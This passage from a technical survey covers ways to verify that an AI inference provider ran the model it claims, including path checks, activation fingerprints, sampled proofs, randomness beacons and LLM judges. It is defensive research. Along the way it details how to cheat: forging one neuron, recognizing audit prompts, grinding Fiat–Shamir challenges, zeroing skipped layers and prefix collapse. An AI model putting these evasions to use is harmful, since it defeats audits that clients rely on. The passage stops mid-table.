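(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A thousand attempts without an acceptance support a rate of at most 0.3%. One acceptance among n attempts raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. A researcher would need about 3.3 × 10¹² attempts without an acceptance to support an error rate of 2⁻⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion). At one attempt per second, that would take about 100,000 years, so an error figure as small as Solberg's 2⁻¹⁰³ can come only from a theorem.

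The trials must also be independent draws from the distribution the claim is about. Ten thousand random checks of one reply count as ten thousand trials for a claim about that reply, but as only one trial for a claim about replies in general. Likewise, a thousand prompts run on one substitute model count as only one trial for a claim about substitute models in general.

### Following a path from output to input

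Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, developed a test with a theorem behind it. They describe a neural network as layers of neurons. Each neuron j adds up the activations of its parents in the previous layer, multiplied by the weights on the connections, and applies a fixed function φ:

a_j = φ(Σ_i w_ij a_i).

The client holds a commitment to the genuine weights, and the provider commits to its trace for each reply. The client can then check this equation on a few entries that it asks the provider to open.

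The simplest test would pick one neuron at random, but Anchuri and colleagues found that it often misses a substitution. Different models tend to compute nearly the same thing in their early layers and diverge in the late ones, so a check that lands early usually passes even when the output is wrong. Their test therefore follows a whole path:

1. The provider sends the output and a commitment to the trace.
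2. The client sends a random challenge. It selects one output neuron, then one of that neuron's parents, then one of that parent's parents, and so on back to the input.
3. The provider opens the activations of the neurons on the path and of all their parents, along with the weights that connect them.
4. The client checks the openings, and checks the equation at every neuron on the path.

The path crosses every layer, including those where the models differ, and it ends at the client's own input, which the provider cannot alter.

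The test takes the provider very little time. For the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama-2-7B, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.4 milliseconds. On the same machine, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove an inference and 2.4 seconds to verify it. The path proof is larger than zkLLM's, about 3.4 megabytes against 183 kilobytes, and it reveals some weights and activations, so it suits open models better than secret ones.

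### The bound on other models

The theorem rests on two conditions, each with its own error probability. The first is trace separation. If two models' outputs for a query differ by at least δ_out, then their traces differ by at least δ_trace, except with probability ε_separation. The second condition concerns the test. When a trace differs from the honest one by at least δ_trace, the test accepts it with probability at most ε_test. A substitute's wrong output can get through only if one of these fails, so the overall error satisfies

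ε ≤ ε_test + ε_separation.

For example, if ε_separation = 1% and ε_test = 5%, at most 6% of attempts succeed, plus a negligible amount from the commitments.

Anchuri and colleagues call the resulting guarantee other-model soundness. It covers a provider that runs a different model and commits to that model's real trace. Full soundness would cover a provider that returns any output and makes up any trace. They also define an intermediate notion, strong other-model soundness, in which the output comes from a substitute model but the provider may forge the trace. The theorem does not establish full soundness or strong other-model soundness, because trace separation compares the traces of two real models and a forged trace need not come from any model.

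A provider can forge a trace by running the genuine model, changing the value of one neuron in a layer of N, and computing everything after it from the changed value. The equation then fails only at that neuron, and a random path passes through it with probability 1/N. Llama-2-7B's output layer has 32,000 neurons, one for each token in its vocabulary, so a provider that raises one token's score above the rest would escape a single-path check 31,999 times in 32,000. This saves no computing, but it lets the provider choose the reply.

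Sampling more paths improves detection only slowly. To have a 95% chance of sampling a single bad neuron in a layer of 4,096, the client needs about 12,300 paths, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule. At 3.4 megabytes each, the proofs would total about 42 gigabytes, three times the size of the model's weights. Anchuri and colleagues state the 1/N limit and leave full soundness for language models as an open problem. They are also looking at ways to sample more often from the neurons where tampering has the most effect.

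### Experiments on ResNet-18 and Llama-2-7B

To test trace separation, Anchuri and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, one to distinguish dogs from cats and the other to distinguish dogs from squirrels. They ran both on 3,522 photographs of dogs and followed 50 random paths for each photograph, 176,100 in all. At each layer they fed both models' activations through the genuine model's weights and measured how far apart the results were, a distance they call the separation value. The lowest average along any path was 0.070. They also tested two pairs of classifiers with more similar tasks. The lowest value was 0.081 for a pair that learned the same task from different dog photographs, and 0.089 for a pair that learned to recognize dog breeds.

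For language models, the chat version of Llama-2-7B served as the genuine model and the base version as the substitute. Their weights differ by about 5% on average. Across 25 texts, the mean separation rose from about 0.013 in the first of the model's 32 blocks to 0.267 in the last.

The researchers then tried to forge traces for the chat model. In one attack, they used gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, to search for activations that fit a given output. Over about 3.5 million paths, the separation from the honest trace never fell below 0.373. Another attack, which swapped the scores of the most and least likely tokens and adjusted the activations to match, came much closer, with a minimum separation of 0.031.

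These results support trace separation for the models tested, but they are weaker evidence about the test's error rate. The separation value measures distance from the honest trace, which the client does not have, so the client instead checks whether the trace it receives agrees with the genuine weights. In the one-neuron forgery, every later activation can move away from its honest value while all but one of the equations still hold, so a large separation value doesn't establish that the client would have rejected the trace.

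The number of independent trials is also small. The 3.5 million paths come from about two dozen prompts, and 25 prompts without a failure support an upper bound of only about 12% on the failure rate, for that one attack. The experiment uses only one pair of language models, a base version and a chat version that cost the same to run. It is relevant to a provider that wants to drop the chat model's safety training, but a provider that wants to save money would use a smaller or quantized model. The paper leaves quantized models to future work. It also describes how to estimate ε_test and ε_separation using five to ten substitutes, but reports no estimates.

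A practical version needs a tolerance, because honest floating-point results vary slightly. Anchuri and colleagues tested different tolerances against an attack that works backwards through a three-layer network by inverting its weight matrices. The share of forgeries that passed at all three layers rose from zero at a tolerance of 0.001 to 11.7% at 0.01 and 73.3% at 0.1.

### Rerunning the model with a tolerance

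A verifier that has the weights and a suitable GPU can feed the prompt and the finished reply through the model together and compare its results with the provider's. As with Sable's trace, this takes much less time than generating the reply one token at a time. The verifier then has to decide how much disagreement to attribute to rounding.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations from the model's last layer. Rounding errors affect small values most, and these can cancel to exactly zero on one machine but not on another, so TOPLOC uses only the 128 largest values. The provider records them once every 32 tokens and encodes them as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes them and compares the exponents, which give each number's rough size, and the mantissas, which give its digits. For the 16-bit format BF16, the verifier accepts if at most 38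 of the 128 exponents differ and, where exponents match, the mantissas have a mean difference of at most 10 and a median difference of at most 8.

| Case | Exponents that differ, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on different GPUs | at most 20 |
| Same model with different attention software | at most 28 |
| Threshold | 38 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid the topic of poverty | at least 74 |
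| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | at least 95 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

The test made no false acceptances or false rejections on these cases. However, Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing error statistics from the same experiments, so the perfect score comes from the data used to set them. Zero rejections on 400 new honest prompts would support a false-rejection rate of at most 0.75%.

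The cheats in the table are also fairly easy to detect. Ong and colleagues report that the margin between BF16 and 8-bit inference is small, and they expect slight changes to a prompt or to fine-tuned weights to be much harder to detect. The method cannot detect a provider that writes the reply with a small model, runs the large model once over the finished text, and records the large model's activations. The verifier accepts these activations because they are genuine. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a fingerprint proves only that the large model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it.

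The main test that Karvonen and colleagues propose, Token-DiFR, checks how the provider chose each token. Many inference programs choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce them. Suppose the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "Paris" and 7.30 for "the", and the provider returned "the". Rounding could easily explain this gap of 0.01, but not a gap of 3. More than 98% of tokens match exactly, so their gap is zero. The verifier caps very large gaps and averages the rest over a batch of tokens.

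The experiments covered three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and generated about a million tokens for each configuration. Half of the data was used to set the classifiers and the other half to measure them, at false-rejection rates of up to 1%. Detection of 4-bit quantization was nearly perfect after 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, in which the provider stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A companion test, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization, but like TOPLOC it cannot verify how the provider chose the text.

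Calibrating the test required deciding which runs count as honest. For one of the models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a widely used software library gave results about as far from the others as the 8-bit storage did. Karvonen and colleagues excluded the library from the honest runs, so a provider that used it in good faith could fail the test. Even without it, differences between honest runs on different hardware hid the smallest deviations, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, which makes the model pick unlikely tokens slightly more often. The test did detect these deviations when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

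Averaging over a batch also makes occasional cheating hard to detect. If the provider substitutes on a random fraction ρ of requests, the average shifts in proportion to ρ, so the number of tokens needed to detect the substitution grows roughly as 1/ρ². A substitution that takes 300 tokens to detect when it affects every request would take about 30,000 at ρ = 10% and 3 million at ρ = 1%.

### Tests that use only the replies

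A client without activations or a shared seed can still compare many replies from an endpoint with many replies from a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether the two samples come from the same distribution. They measure the similarity of two replies by the number of positions at which both have the same token. The statistic is

(average similarity within the endpoint's replies) + (average similarity within the reference replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups).

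If replies in each group agree with each other at 12 positions on average, but agree with the other group at only 9, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To find out whether 6 is unusually large, the client can shuffle all the replies into two random groups many times, recomputing the statistic each time. The client flags the endpoint if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of 6 or more.

In simulations with 25 prompts, ten replies to each and 50 tokens per reply, the test caught quantized or watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%, so the median false-acceptance rate was 22.6%. It rarely detected a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It always detected when one model replaced another, except between some members of the Llama family, where power fell to about 75%. These exceptions include the substitution that introduced this subject, a large Llama replaced by a smaller one,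 which Gao and colleagues tested with the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

This test flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. If all 31 had matched the genuine model, a 5% false-rejection rate would have produced one or two flags on average, so chance cannot account for most of the 11. The test does not identify the cause of a flag, which could be quantization, a watermark or a bug in the sampling code. Some endpoints were further from the genuine model than a completely different model would have been.

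Zhang and colleagues applied the same test to three unofficial resellers, and it flagged GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 at one of them on two benchmarks. They warn that a pass would not certify faithful service, since the test compares the distributions only on the samples collected. Other output tests can also miss smaller changes. Cai and colleagues' classifiers could not detect 8-bit models, and Karvonen and colleagues report that the rank-based uniformity test, which compares each reply with about 100 from a local copy, does not reliably detect them either. With a shared seed, Token-DiFR detects 8-bit models within a few thousand tokens.

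### TensorCommitments

TOPLOC checks only the last layer, so a provider could tamper with earlier layers undetected if the final activations stay nearly unchanged. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi et al., 2026) has the provider commit to the activations of every block of the model. The verifier then chooses some layers, asks the provider to open entries in them, and checks those entries within a tolerance by recomputing them from the weights, which does not require a GPU. For LLaMA2-13B, the provider's extra work added 0.97% to the time of a ten-second inference, and verification took 12 milliseconds.

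Suppose the provider falsifies a fraction r of the entries in one layer by more than the tolerance. If the verifier picks that layer with probability p and checks k random entries in it, then

Pr[accept] ≤ 1 − p[1 − (1 − r)ᵏ] + negl(λ).

With p = 0.5, k = 20 and r = 10%, the provider escapes detection at most 56% of the time. If it falsifies only one entry in 4,096, the bound rises to 99.8%, so the check still offers almost no guarantee of catching a single altered neuron.

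In Baser and colleagues' tests, which included attacks designed to deceive TOPLOC, their method detected 96% of attacks and TOPLOC detected 83%. The largest improvement, 48%, was against attacks that tampered with the prompt. Among attacks that save the provider computing, the gap was widest for 4-bit quantization, where their method detected 90% and TOPLOC 62%. When the provider skipped layers, the rates were 99% and 97%.

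The verifier cannot check every layer, so Baser and colleagues rank the layers by how strongly they expect a disturbance there to change the output. A provider that knows the ranking can confine its tampering to layers the verifier never checks. To prevent this, the verifier waits for the provider's commitment, then audits the highest-ranked layers with probability γ and a random selection of layers otherwise. The table gives the results against a provider that knows this policy.

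| γ | Attacks that escape | Attacks that escape and change the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 10.6% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% | 5.4% |
| 1 | 100% | 4.0% |

At γ = 1, every attack escapes detection, but few change the output, because the unchecked layers affect it least. A client that cares only about the reply might accept this, but one that wants to know whether the provider ran the whole model should not, since the provider could skip the unchecked layers every time without being caught.

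### A provider that knows the test

All these error rates come from experiments on particular cheats, and a provider that has read the paper can choose another. Karvonen and colleagues demonstrate this with a test based on cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the provider's tokens are, on average, under the genuine model. The test could detect a quantized model at first, but did little better than guessing once they adjusted that model's temperature so that its average matched the original's. Token-DiFR still worked, because changing the temperature cannot make the individual tokens match those set by the shared seed.

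A provider can also use the genuine model when it expects a test and cheat the rest of the time. A client without a shared seed can check replies at temperature zero, where the model always picks its highest-scoring token. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the provider could then serve the genuine model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at every other setting. Cai and colleagues describe the same evasion with audit prompts, where a provider that recognizes the prompts could use the genuine model only for those.

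The best defence is for the verifier to draw its challenge at random after the provider has committed. The error probability then comes from the verifier's own draw, so no assumption about typical cheats is needed. Baser and colleagues' bound has this form. It holds for any false trace if the sampled checks are accurate, although the provider still controls how small r is. A client that shares a seed with the provider can do something similar with ordinary traffic by collecting replies as usual and later auditing a random sample, so there are no special audit prompts for the provider to recognize.

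Repeated testing helps when each test has some chance of detecting cheating. If one audit detects it with probability 5%, then 60 independent audits detect it at least once with probability 95%. But 60 audits with a false-rejection rate of 1% also reject an honest provider at least once with probability 45%, so the client needs to set its threshold for the whole series rather than for each audit. Repetition doesn't help with cheating that the test can't detect, such as tampering with a layer that the verifier never checks.

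The remaining option is to make a weaker claim. *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes lazy providers, which skip work, from adversarial ones, which may do extra work to falsify a result. In its example, the task is to add up a list of prime numbers. The provider records every prime it computes, and the verifier recomputes a random sample of them. This check will probably catch a lazy provider that skipped many primes, but an adversarial one can compute and record every prime correctly and still report the wrong total. To catch that, the verifier has to redo the whole task some of the time.

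Anchuri and colleagues defend other-model soundness on similar grounds. They argue that a provider trying to cut costs will most naturally use an existing cheaper model, and that forging a trace may be too difficult or expensive to be worthwhile. This is reasonable for a client mainly worried about cost-cutting, but it depends on nobody having published a good forging method. Such a method is software, so once one person has written it, other providers can use it for little more than the cost of running it, and the old error rates no longer apply to providers that do.

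## Checking a random part of the computation

A provider can commit to the whole trace of a reply and then prove only the parts that a verifier selects at random. Each selected part gets a cryptographic proof, so the provider has essentially no chance of passing off a false one. A false part can still go unselected, so the client has to decide how large a sample to pay for.

### Sealing the trace

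Sampled Layerwise Proofs, the protocol that Lim and Yong published in September 2026, cuts a model's computation into chunks. A transformer with L blocks gives 2L + 3 of them, so Llama-2-70B, which has 80 blocks, gives 163. The protocol has four steps:

1. The provider runs an integer version of the model and commits to the activations at every boundary between chunks. Neighbouring chunks share a boundary, so the output of one is always the input of the next.
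2. After the provider has fixed all these commitments, a random challenge selects some of the chunks.
3. The provider proves that each selected chunk turns its committed input into its committed output under the registered weights. It also proves the two end chunks every time, which tie the trace to the client's prompt and to the reply.
4. The verifier works out for itself which chunks the provider should have proved, and checks the proofs.

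The end chunks prevent a provider from changing the reply after making the proof, but they do not ensure that the middle of the trace is correct. A provider can invent the activations at some boundary and compute honestly from there to the end. Both end chunks then have valid proofs, even though the provider computed the reply from invented activations.

### The chance of missing every bad chunk

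Suppose the verifier draws s different chunks from M candidates, and b of the candidates are bad. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(M, s) equally likely samples, and C(M − b, s) of them contain only good chunks, so

Pr[the sample misses every bad chunk] = C(M − b, s) / C(M, s).

The chance of accepting a false trace is at most this number plus the proof system's error. For Llama-2-70B, M is 161, because the provider always proves the two end chunks.

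| Bad chunks (b) | Chunks drawn (s) | Chance of drawing a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.86% |
| 1 | 20 | 12.4% |
| 8 | 20 | 66.3% |
| 161 | 3 | 100% |

The last row roughly describes a provider that runs the whole computation with less demanding weights, since almost no chunk would match the registered weights. A single bad chunk saves the provider very little computing, but it may let the provider influence the reply, as in the one-neuron forgery.

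A stronger proof for each chunk would not improve these odds, because if the sample misses the bad chunk, the provider only has to prove true statements.

Repeated audits help if the provider keeps cheating and each audit makes a fresh random draw. If each audit detects cheating with probability p, k audits catch the provider with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1.86%, it takes 37 audits to reach a 50% chance of catching the provider and 160 to reach 95%. Repeated audits are useful for deciding whether to keep using a provider, but a client that needs one particular reply to be right gets only one draw unless it pays for another audit of that reply.

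An auditor can also sample whole requests. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing language model services, considers a provider that cheats on a fraction α of requests and an audit that detects a bad reply with probability d. The provider goes undetected through N audits with probability (1 − αd)ᴺ. For α = 10% and d = 1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 audits to reduce that probability to 5%, regardless of how many requests the service handles. With the 1.86% detection rate above, the auditor needs about 1,600.

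### What the sampled proofs cost

On Llama-2-70B, Lim and Yong committed to all 163 chunks and proved five of them (three random ones and the two ends) in 1,259 seconds. The proof was 4.34 mebibytes, and a verifier without the weights checked it in 46.3 seconds. Producing the trace with the integer model took another 13.5 hours on a machine with 2 terabytes of memory, for a sequence of at most eight tokens. Slow, single-threaded code accounts for most of that time, so the run shows that a proof at this scale is possible but is little guide to what a commercial service would pay.

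Sampling can be compared with proving everything on a smaller model, TinyLlama-1.1B. It has 47 chunks, 45 of which can be sampled. The last column shows the result of the coverage formula for a single bad chunk.

| Random chunks | Commit and prove | Verify | Proof size | Chance of drawing one bad chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5 s | 0.9 s | 75.5 KiB | 0% |
| 2 | 159.1 s | 1.5 s | 1.25 MiB | 4.4% |
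| 5 | 276.8 s | 1.7 s | 1.77 MiB | 11.1% |
| 10 | 324.7 s | 3.7 s | 5.08 MiB | 22.2% |
| 45 | 1,256.1 s | 17.7 s | 25.98 MiB | 100% |

Proving five of the 45 chunks, chosen at random, takes 22% as much work as the full proof. If only one chunk is bad, this finds it 11% of the time. If 20 are bad, it finds at least one 96% of the time. Sampling is therefore worthwhile for detecting cheating that affects much of the computation, but inefficient for finding a single bad chunk.

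Most of the proving time is spent on the weights, so a provider can save time by proving several requests together. Lim and Yong packed twelve short requests into one trace and proved it in 181.9 seconds, compared with an estimated 1,188 seconds for twelve separate proofs. However, all twelve requests share one random sample, so a client who counted the packed proof as twelve independent audits would overestimate the chance of catching a cheating provider.

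### Grinding a sample

The coverage formula assumes that the provider cannot influence which chunks are checked. If the challenge is just a hash of the provider's own commitments, as in the Fiat–Shamir transform, the provider can cheat by grinding, which means inventing some activations and changing the commitment repeatedly until the hash selects only correct chunks.

Lim and Yong measured this attack on GPT-2, with two bad chunks among 25 candidates. Each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, because the provider only has to recommit one boundary, without rerunning the model.

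| Chunks drawn | Chance of detection in one draw | Average attempts to escape | Most attempts in 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 1.11 | 3 |
| 3 | 23.0% | 1.35 | 5 |
| 5 | 36.7% | 1.64 | 6 |
| 10 | 65.0% | 3.00 | 16 |

The slowest run took about a fifth of a second. At this speed, drawing more chunks is a weak defence. Even if only one sample in a million missed the bad chunks, the same laptop would find such a sample in about three and a half hours.

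### One commitment, then a public random value

The remedy is to choose the sample with a random value generated only after the provider has committed. Lim and Yong require an auditor to assign an identifier to each request, and a trusted service to record exactly one set of commitments for that identifier. The auditor then sends a fresh random number, or the parties wait for a public one whose release time they agreed in advance. Their software can check a proof against such a value, but they leave the recording service for others to build, and their timing runs used the grindable version.

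Public random values come from a randomness beacon such as drand, a network whose members jointly publish a new value every three seconds. Nobody can predict the next value unless enough members collude. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses drand to audit private datasets, where the owner would like to show auditors only the good items. The owner commits to every item and registers the commitment with several independent servers. The beacon's value two rounds later selects the items that the owner must reveal. The servers refuse any commitment that arrives too close to the release of that value.

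A beacon alone does not stop a cheating owner from registering many commitments and keeping the one whose sample contains the fewest bad items. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect when ten of 1,000 items are bad and auditors see 100. The owner's probability of escaping detection rises from 0.35 with one commitment to 0.88 with five secret attempts. Their servers therefore accept only one commitment under each agreed name, which works as long as at least one of the required servers is honest.

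The owner could also abandon an unlucky draw, blame a server failure and start again under a new name. To prevent this, the auditor asks the servers directly what they registered under the original name. If they hold a commitment and the owner cannot produce a complete set of revealed items for it, the audit fails. An honest owner can also fail the audit if one server breaks down. Similarly, a language model provider could refuse to answer after seeing which chunks it must prove, so a client has to count such refusals or treat them as failures.

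Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, apply the same ordering to whole jobs. In their Open Inference Market, people rent out their graphics processors to run models for strangers. Before a job starts, a signed record names the future round of public randomness that will decide whether to audit it. The worker delivers the output, and a signed receipt R goes into a public log. The random value ρ appears only after the deadline for logging. An auditor then checks the job if

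H(label ‖ H(R) ‖ ρ) / 2²⁵⁶ < p,

where H is a 256-bit hash function, ‖ means joining strings together, the label is a fixed piece of text, and p is the published audit rate. The left side behaves like a random number between 0 and 1, so p = 0.001 selects about one job in a thousand. Anyone can repeat the calculation, which prevents the market's operator from sparing a friend or singling out a rival. A job with no receipt goes to a dispute process, since a worker could otherwise avoid audits by withholding receipts. Audits this rare deter cheating only if a worker who is caught loses much more than the cheating saved.

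*OVIG* (2026) uses this order for outsourced training, too. The provider finishes the training run and posts its commitments before a random draw selects the intervals to check.

### Sample sizes that allow for retries

A client may want a receipt that anyone can check later, without a beacon or a live auditor. The sample then has to be large enough to remain safe even if the provider grinds, retrying until it gets a sample that misses the bad parts. FlashProve-Next, Song's November 2026 system, takes this approach and keeps the provider's ordinary floating-point software. It divides the computation into blocks and calls a block bad if its output differs from the correct one by more than rounding can explain. Blocks that require more computing are more likely to be sampled.

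Let σ be the smallest fraction of bad work that the system promises to catch, measured by computing cost. If at least that fraction is bad, k independent samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − σ)ᵏ. A provider that can try Q times succeeds with probability at most Q times as much. To keep this below ε, the system needs

Q(1 − σ)ᵏ ≤ ε, or k ≥ ln(Q/ε) / −ln(1 − σ).

Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service and limits the total error to 2⁻⁴⁰. With σ = 0.5, each sample halves the provider's chance of passing with false work, so the formula gives 64 + 40 = 104 samples. Song reserves half of the permitted error for other ways the proof could fail, which raises the number to 105.

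The system draws 105 samples from each of three pools: the computation on the prompt, the computation on the generated text, and the choice of each token. Sampling from a single pool would miss some of the most profitable cheating. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, generating the reply is only about 5% of the computation, so a provider could use a cheaper model for the whole reply and stay far below σ. Lowering σ requires more samples, and proving time grows roughly in proportion to their number.

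| Fraction σ | Samples per pool | Samples in all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 315 |
| 0.3 | 205 | 615 |
| 0.2 | 327 | 981 |
| 0.1 | 691 | 2,073 |

Because a provider can grind each round of a proof separately, Song also requires every later round to have an error of at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁶.

If a client or auditor records the commitment and then supplies the random seed, fewer samples are enough. Song offers such a mode with 51 samples per pool, 153 in all, for an error of 2⁻²⁰ and up to 2³⁰ attempts.

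Even FlashProve-Next's sampled proofs are slow. For Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, the 315-sample proof took 3,878 seconds on a consumer graphics card, about 1,000 times as long as generating the reply. The 153-sample version took 570 seconds on a larger card, about 103 times as long. Song suggests proving at most 1% of replies to keep the total cost of proving below the cost of serving the replies. For FlashProve, which covers every step of an integer model, Song gives a ratio between about 71 and 93, though with a different baseline and a much larger model. Sampling has therefore not yet reduced the relative overhead of this kind of proof. One reason is that FlashProve-Next also does much extra work to hide the model's architecture and which blocks it sampled.

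### What a tolerated fraction permits

The guarantee doesn't cover replies in which less than a fraction σ of the work is bad. Song writes that, at the default setting, a provider may skip just under half of the computation in a pool, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, on every reply.

The sampling check is somewhat stricter than the guarantee, because a single bad sample invalidates a proof. A provider below the threshold has to keep trying until every sample misses the bad parts of the computation. For one pool of 105 samples, the formula gives the average number of attempts.

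| Bad fraction of the pool | Average attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3 |
| 5% | 220 |
| 10% | 64,000 |
| 30% | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

A provider can get a new draw just by changing the random salt in its commitment. At a million attempts per second, a provider with 10% bad work would find a draw that passes in less than a tenth of a second, so in practice that work can pass every time. With 30% bad work, one machine running at that speed would need nearly 600 years.

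How much this matters depends on what the client is worried about. In a 500-token reply, 1% is five tokens, which is enough to reverse a medical recommendation or change an account number. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the system's goals and targets providers that cut costs. Cost-cutting usually damages much of the computation. In tests on Qwen3-0.6B, 4-bit quantization made 68% of the work bad, and substituting another small model made 82% bad.

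Some shortcuts leave much less bad work for a random check to find. Song skipped every other layer and recorded zeros as the inputs to the skipped operations. This saved 38% of the computing, but only 0.011% of the work counted as bad, because any matrix times zero is zero and so the equations for the skipped layers held exactly. The system now also counts a block as bad if anything it depends on is bad, up to three steps back, which raised the share of work counted as bad to 98.7%.

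The check still misses a cheat called prefix collapse, in which the provider sets the activations for the earlier part of a conversation to zero from some layer onwards. Song estimates that in an 80-layer model this could remove 92% of the computation on that part while only about 4% of the work counted as bad. Nobody has measured how it affects the quality of replies. Song classes it as exotic and out of scope because a provider would do it only to fool this check, but that assumption is risky when the method's description is public.

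A provider could also exploit the tolerances, even if the verifier checks every block. Lim and Yong cite Or Zamir's construction of neural networks in which small deviations, each within its layer's tolerance, add up to control the final output. A provider that supplies its own weights could choose such a network.

### Spreading one error over many positions

A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is a redundantly encoded trace, like the one that Babai and colleagues' Checker reads in a few random places. It removes the main weakness of sampling, which is that one bad step is hard to find. According to *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them*, some versions read as few as three random bits per check.

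Polynomials show how an encoding can do this. Suppose a computation has M steps, and E(X) is a polynomial whose value at X = i is the error in step i. If every step is right, E is zero at 1, 2, …, M, so it is a multiple of

Z(X) = (X − 1)(X − 2)…(X − M).

The provider commits to its trace, encoded as polynomials, and to another polynomial, Q. The verifier can calculate E at any point from the trace polynomials. It picks a random point r and tests whether E(r) = Q(r)·Z(r). If even one step is wrong, E is not a multiple of Z, so no choice of Q makes the two sides the same polynomial. As in sum-check, the two sides can then agree at no more points than their degree. With a degree of at most 1,000 and a million points to choose from, the test misses the error at most 0.1% of the time. Checking one of 161 unencoded steps at random would miss a single bad step 99.4% of the time. The verifier also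 needs evidence that the committed strings are polynomials of low degree, which the closeness tests for error-correcting codes provide.

Repeating a PCP check also reduces the chance of missing an error much faster than drawing more chunks does. If each check has a 1/2 chance of missing an error, 20 checks reduce that chance to about one in a million, however few steps are wrong. Checking 20 of the 161 chunks of Llama-2-70B would find a single bad one only 12.4% of the time. Lim and Yong point out that their trace lacks this amplification because it has no error-correcting encoding.

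This adds work for the prover, which must encode the entire trace, including everything the verifier will never read, and the encoding is longer than the trace. The prover must also turn every step into equations between polynomials. In Sampled Layerwise Proofs, by contrast, the provider commits to all the boundaries but does the compute-intensive proving only for the sampled chunks.

In *On the Concrete Efficiency of Probabilistically-Checkable Proofs*, Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues (2012) called PCPs the computational bottleneck of the cryptographic systems built on them. They constructed the first PCP with a very fast verifier whose prover, for a computation of T steps, needs T steps multiplied by a power of log T. Even that factor can be large, since the square of log₂ T is 1,600 when T = 2⁴⁰. They also asked how large a problem must be before the encoding takes less work than rerunning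 the computation. For the main component, which tests whether a string is close to a Reed–Solomon codeword, they lowered this threshold from 2⁶⁸³ to 2⁴³, or about nine trillion.

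## Acceptance by evaluators and committees

For subjective tasks, such as writing a summary, the receipt is an evaluator's verdict instead of a proof or a random check. Its soundness depends on how often the evaluator approves bad work.

### The error rate that matters

The relevant figure is the false approval rate, the probability that the evaluator approves an output that fails the acceptance condition:

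β = Pr[approve | ψ_T(y) = 0].

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does not determine this rate. If a fraction g of the outputs is good and the evaluator approves a fraction s of the good ones, then

accuracy = g·s + (1 − g)(1 − β).

When bad outputs are rare, the second term is small whatever β is. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues had 14 language models judge feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts found about 7.5% of the feedback invalid. Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid. A judge with exactly those rates would be right 91% of the time and still approve 75% of bad outputs.

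Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other judge, but approved only 83.8% of the valid feedback. By the same formula, its accuracy is about 82%, while a judge that approved everything would score 92.5%. A client who chose a judge by accuracy would therefore pick a more lenient one.

The provider can also change g. If it submits nothing but bad work, the accuracy of the 91% judge falls to 25%.

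### Fourteen models judge 120 answers

Sun and colleagues used 120 answers, 48 good and 72 bad, from HelpSteer2, a public collection of requests and answers with human ratings. Fourteen models scored each answer for relevance, correctness, completeness and fit to the user's requirements, without seeing the human ratings. A score of 3 or more counted as approval. The table gives the results for four models from the Qwen family. Its last column is the approval rate for good answers minus the approval rate for bad answers, s − β.

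| Model | Bad answers approved (of 72) | False approval rate | Good answers withheld (of 48) | Gap, s − β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 79% | 4 | 13 points |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 39% | 17 | 26 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 26% | 19 | 34 points |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 22% | 25 | 26 points |

Models that approved fewer bad answers also withheld approval from more good ones. The gap between the approval rates for good and bad answers was the same for the 4B model and Qwen3.6 Plus, so on this sample Qwen3.6 Plus was stricter but no better at telling good answers from bad. A client can always lower the false approval rate by choosing a stricter judge, but honest providers then lose payment for good work.

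The rates are also imprecise. With only 72 bad answers, the 95% confidence interval for the 9B model runs from about 18% to 38%. The rates also depend on the mix of answers, so a provider that submitted only near misses might get more of them approved than these averages suggest.

### Voting rules and missing verdicts

A client might hope a second judge will catch the first one's mistakes. Sun and colleagues combined the recorded verdicts of Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B, then added those of Ministral 3 3B.

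| Committee | Approvals required | Bad answers approved (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1 | 19 |
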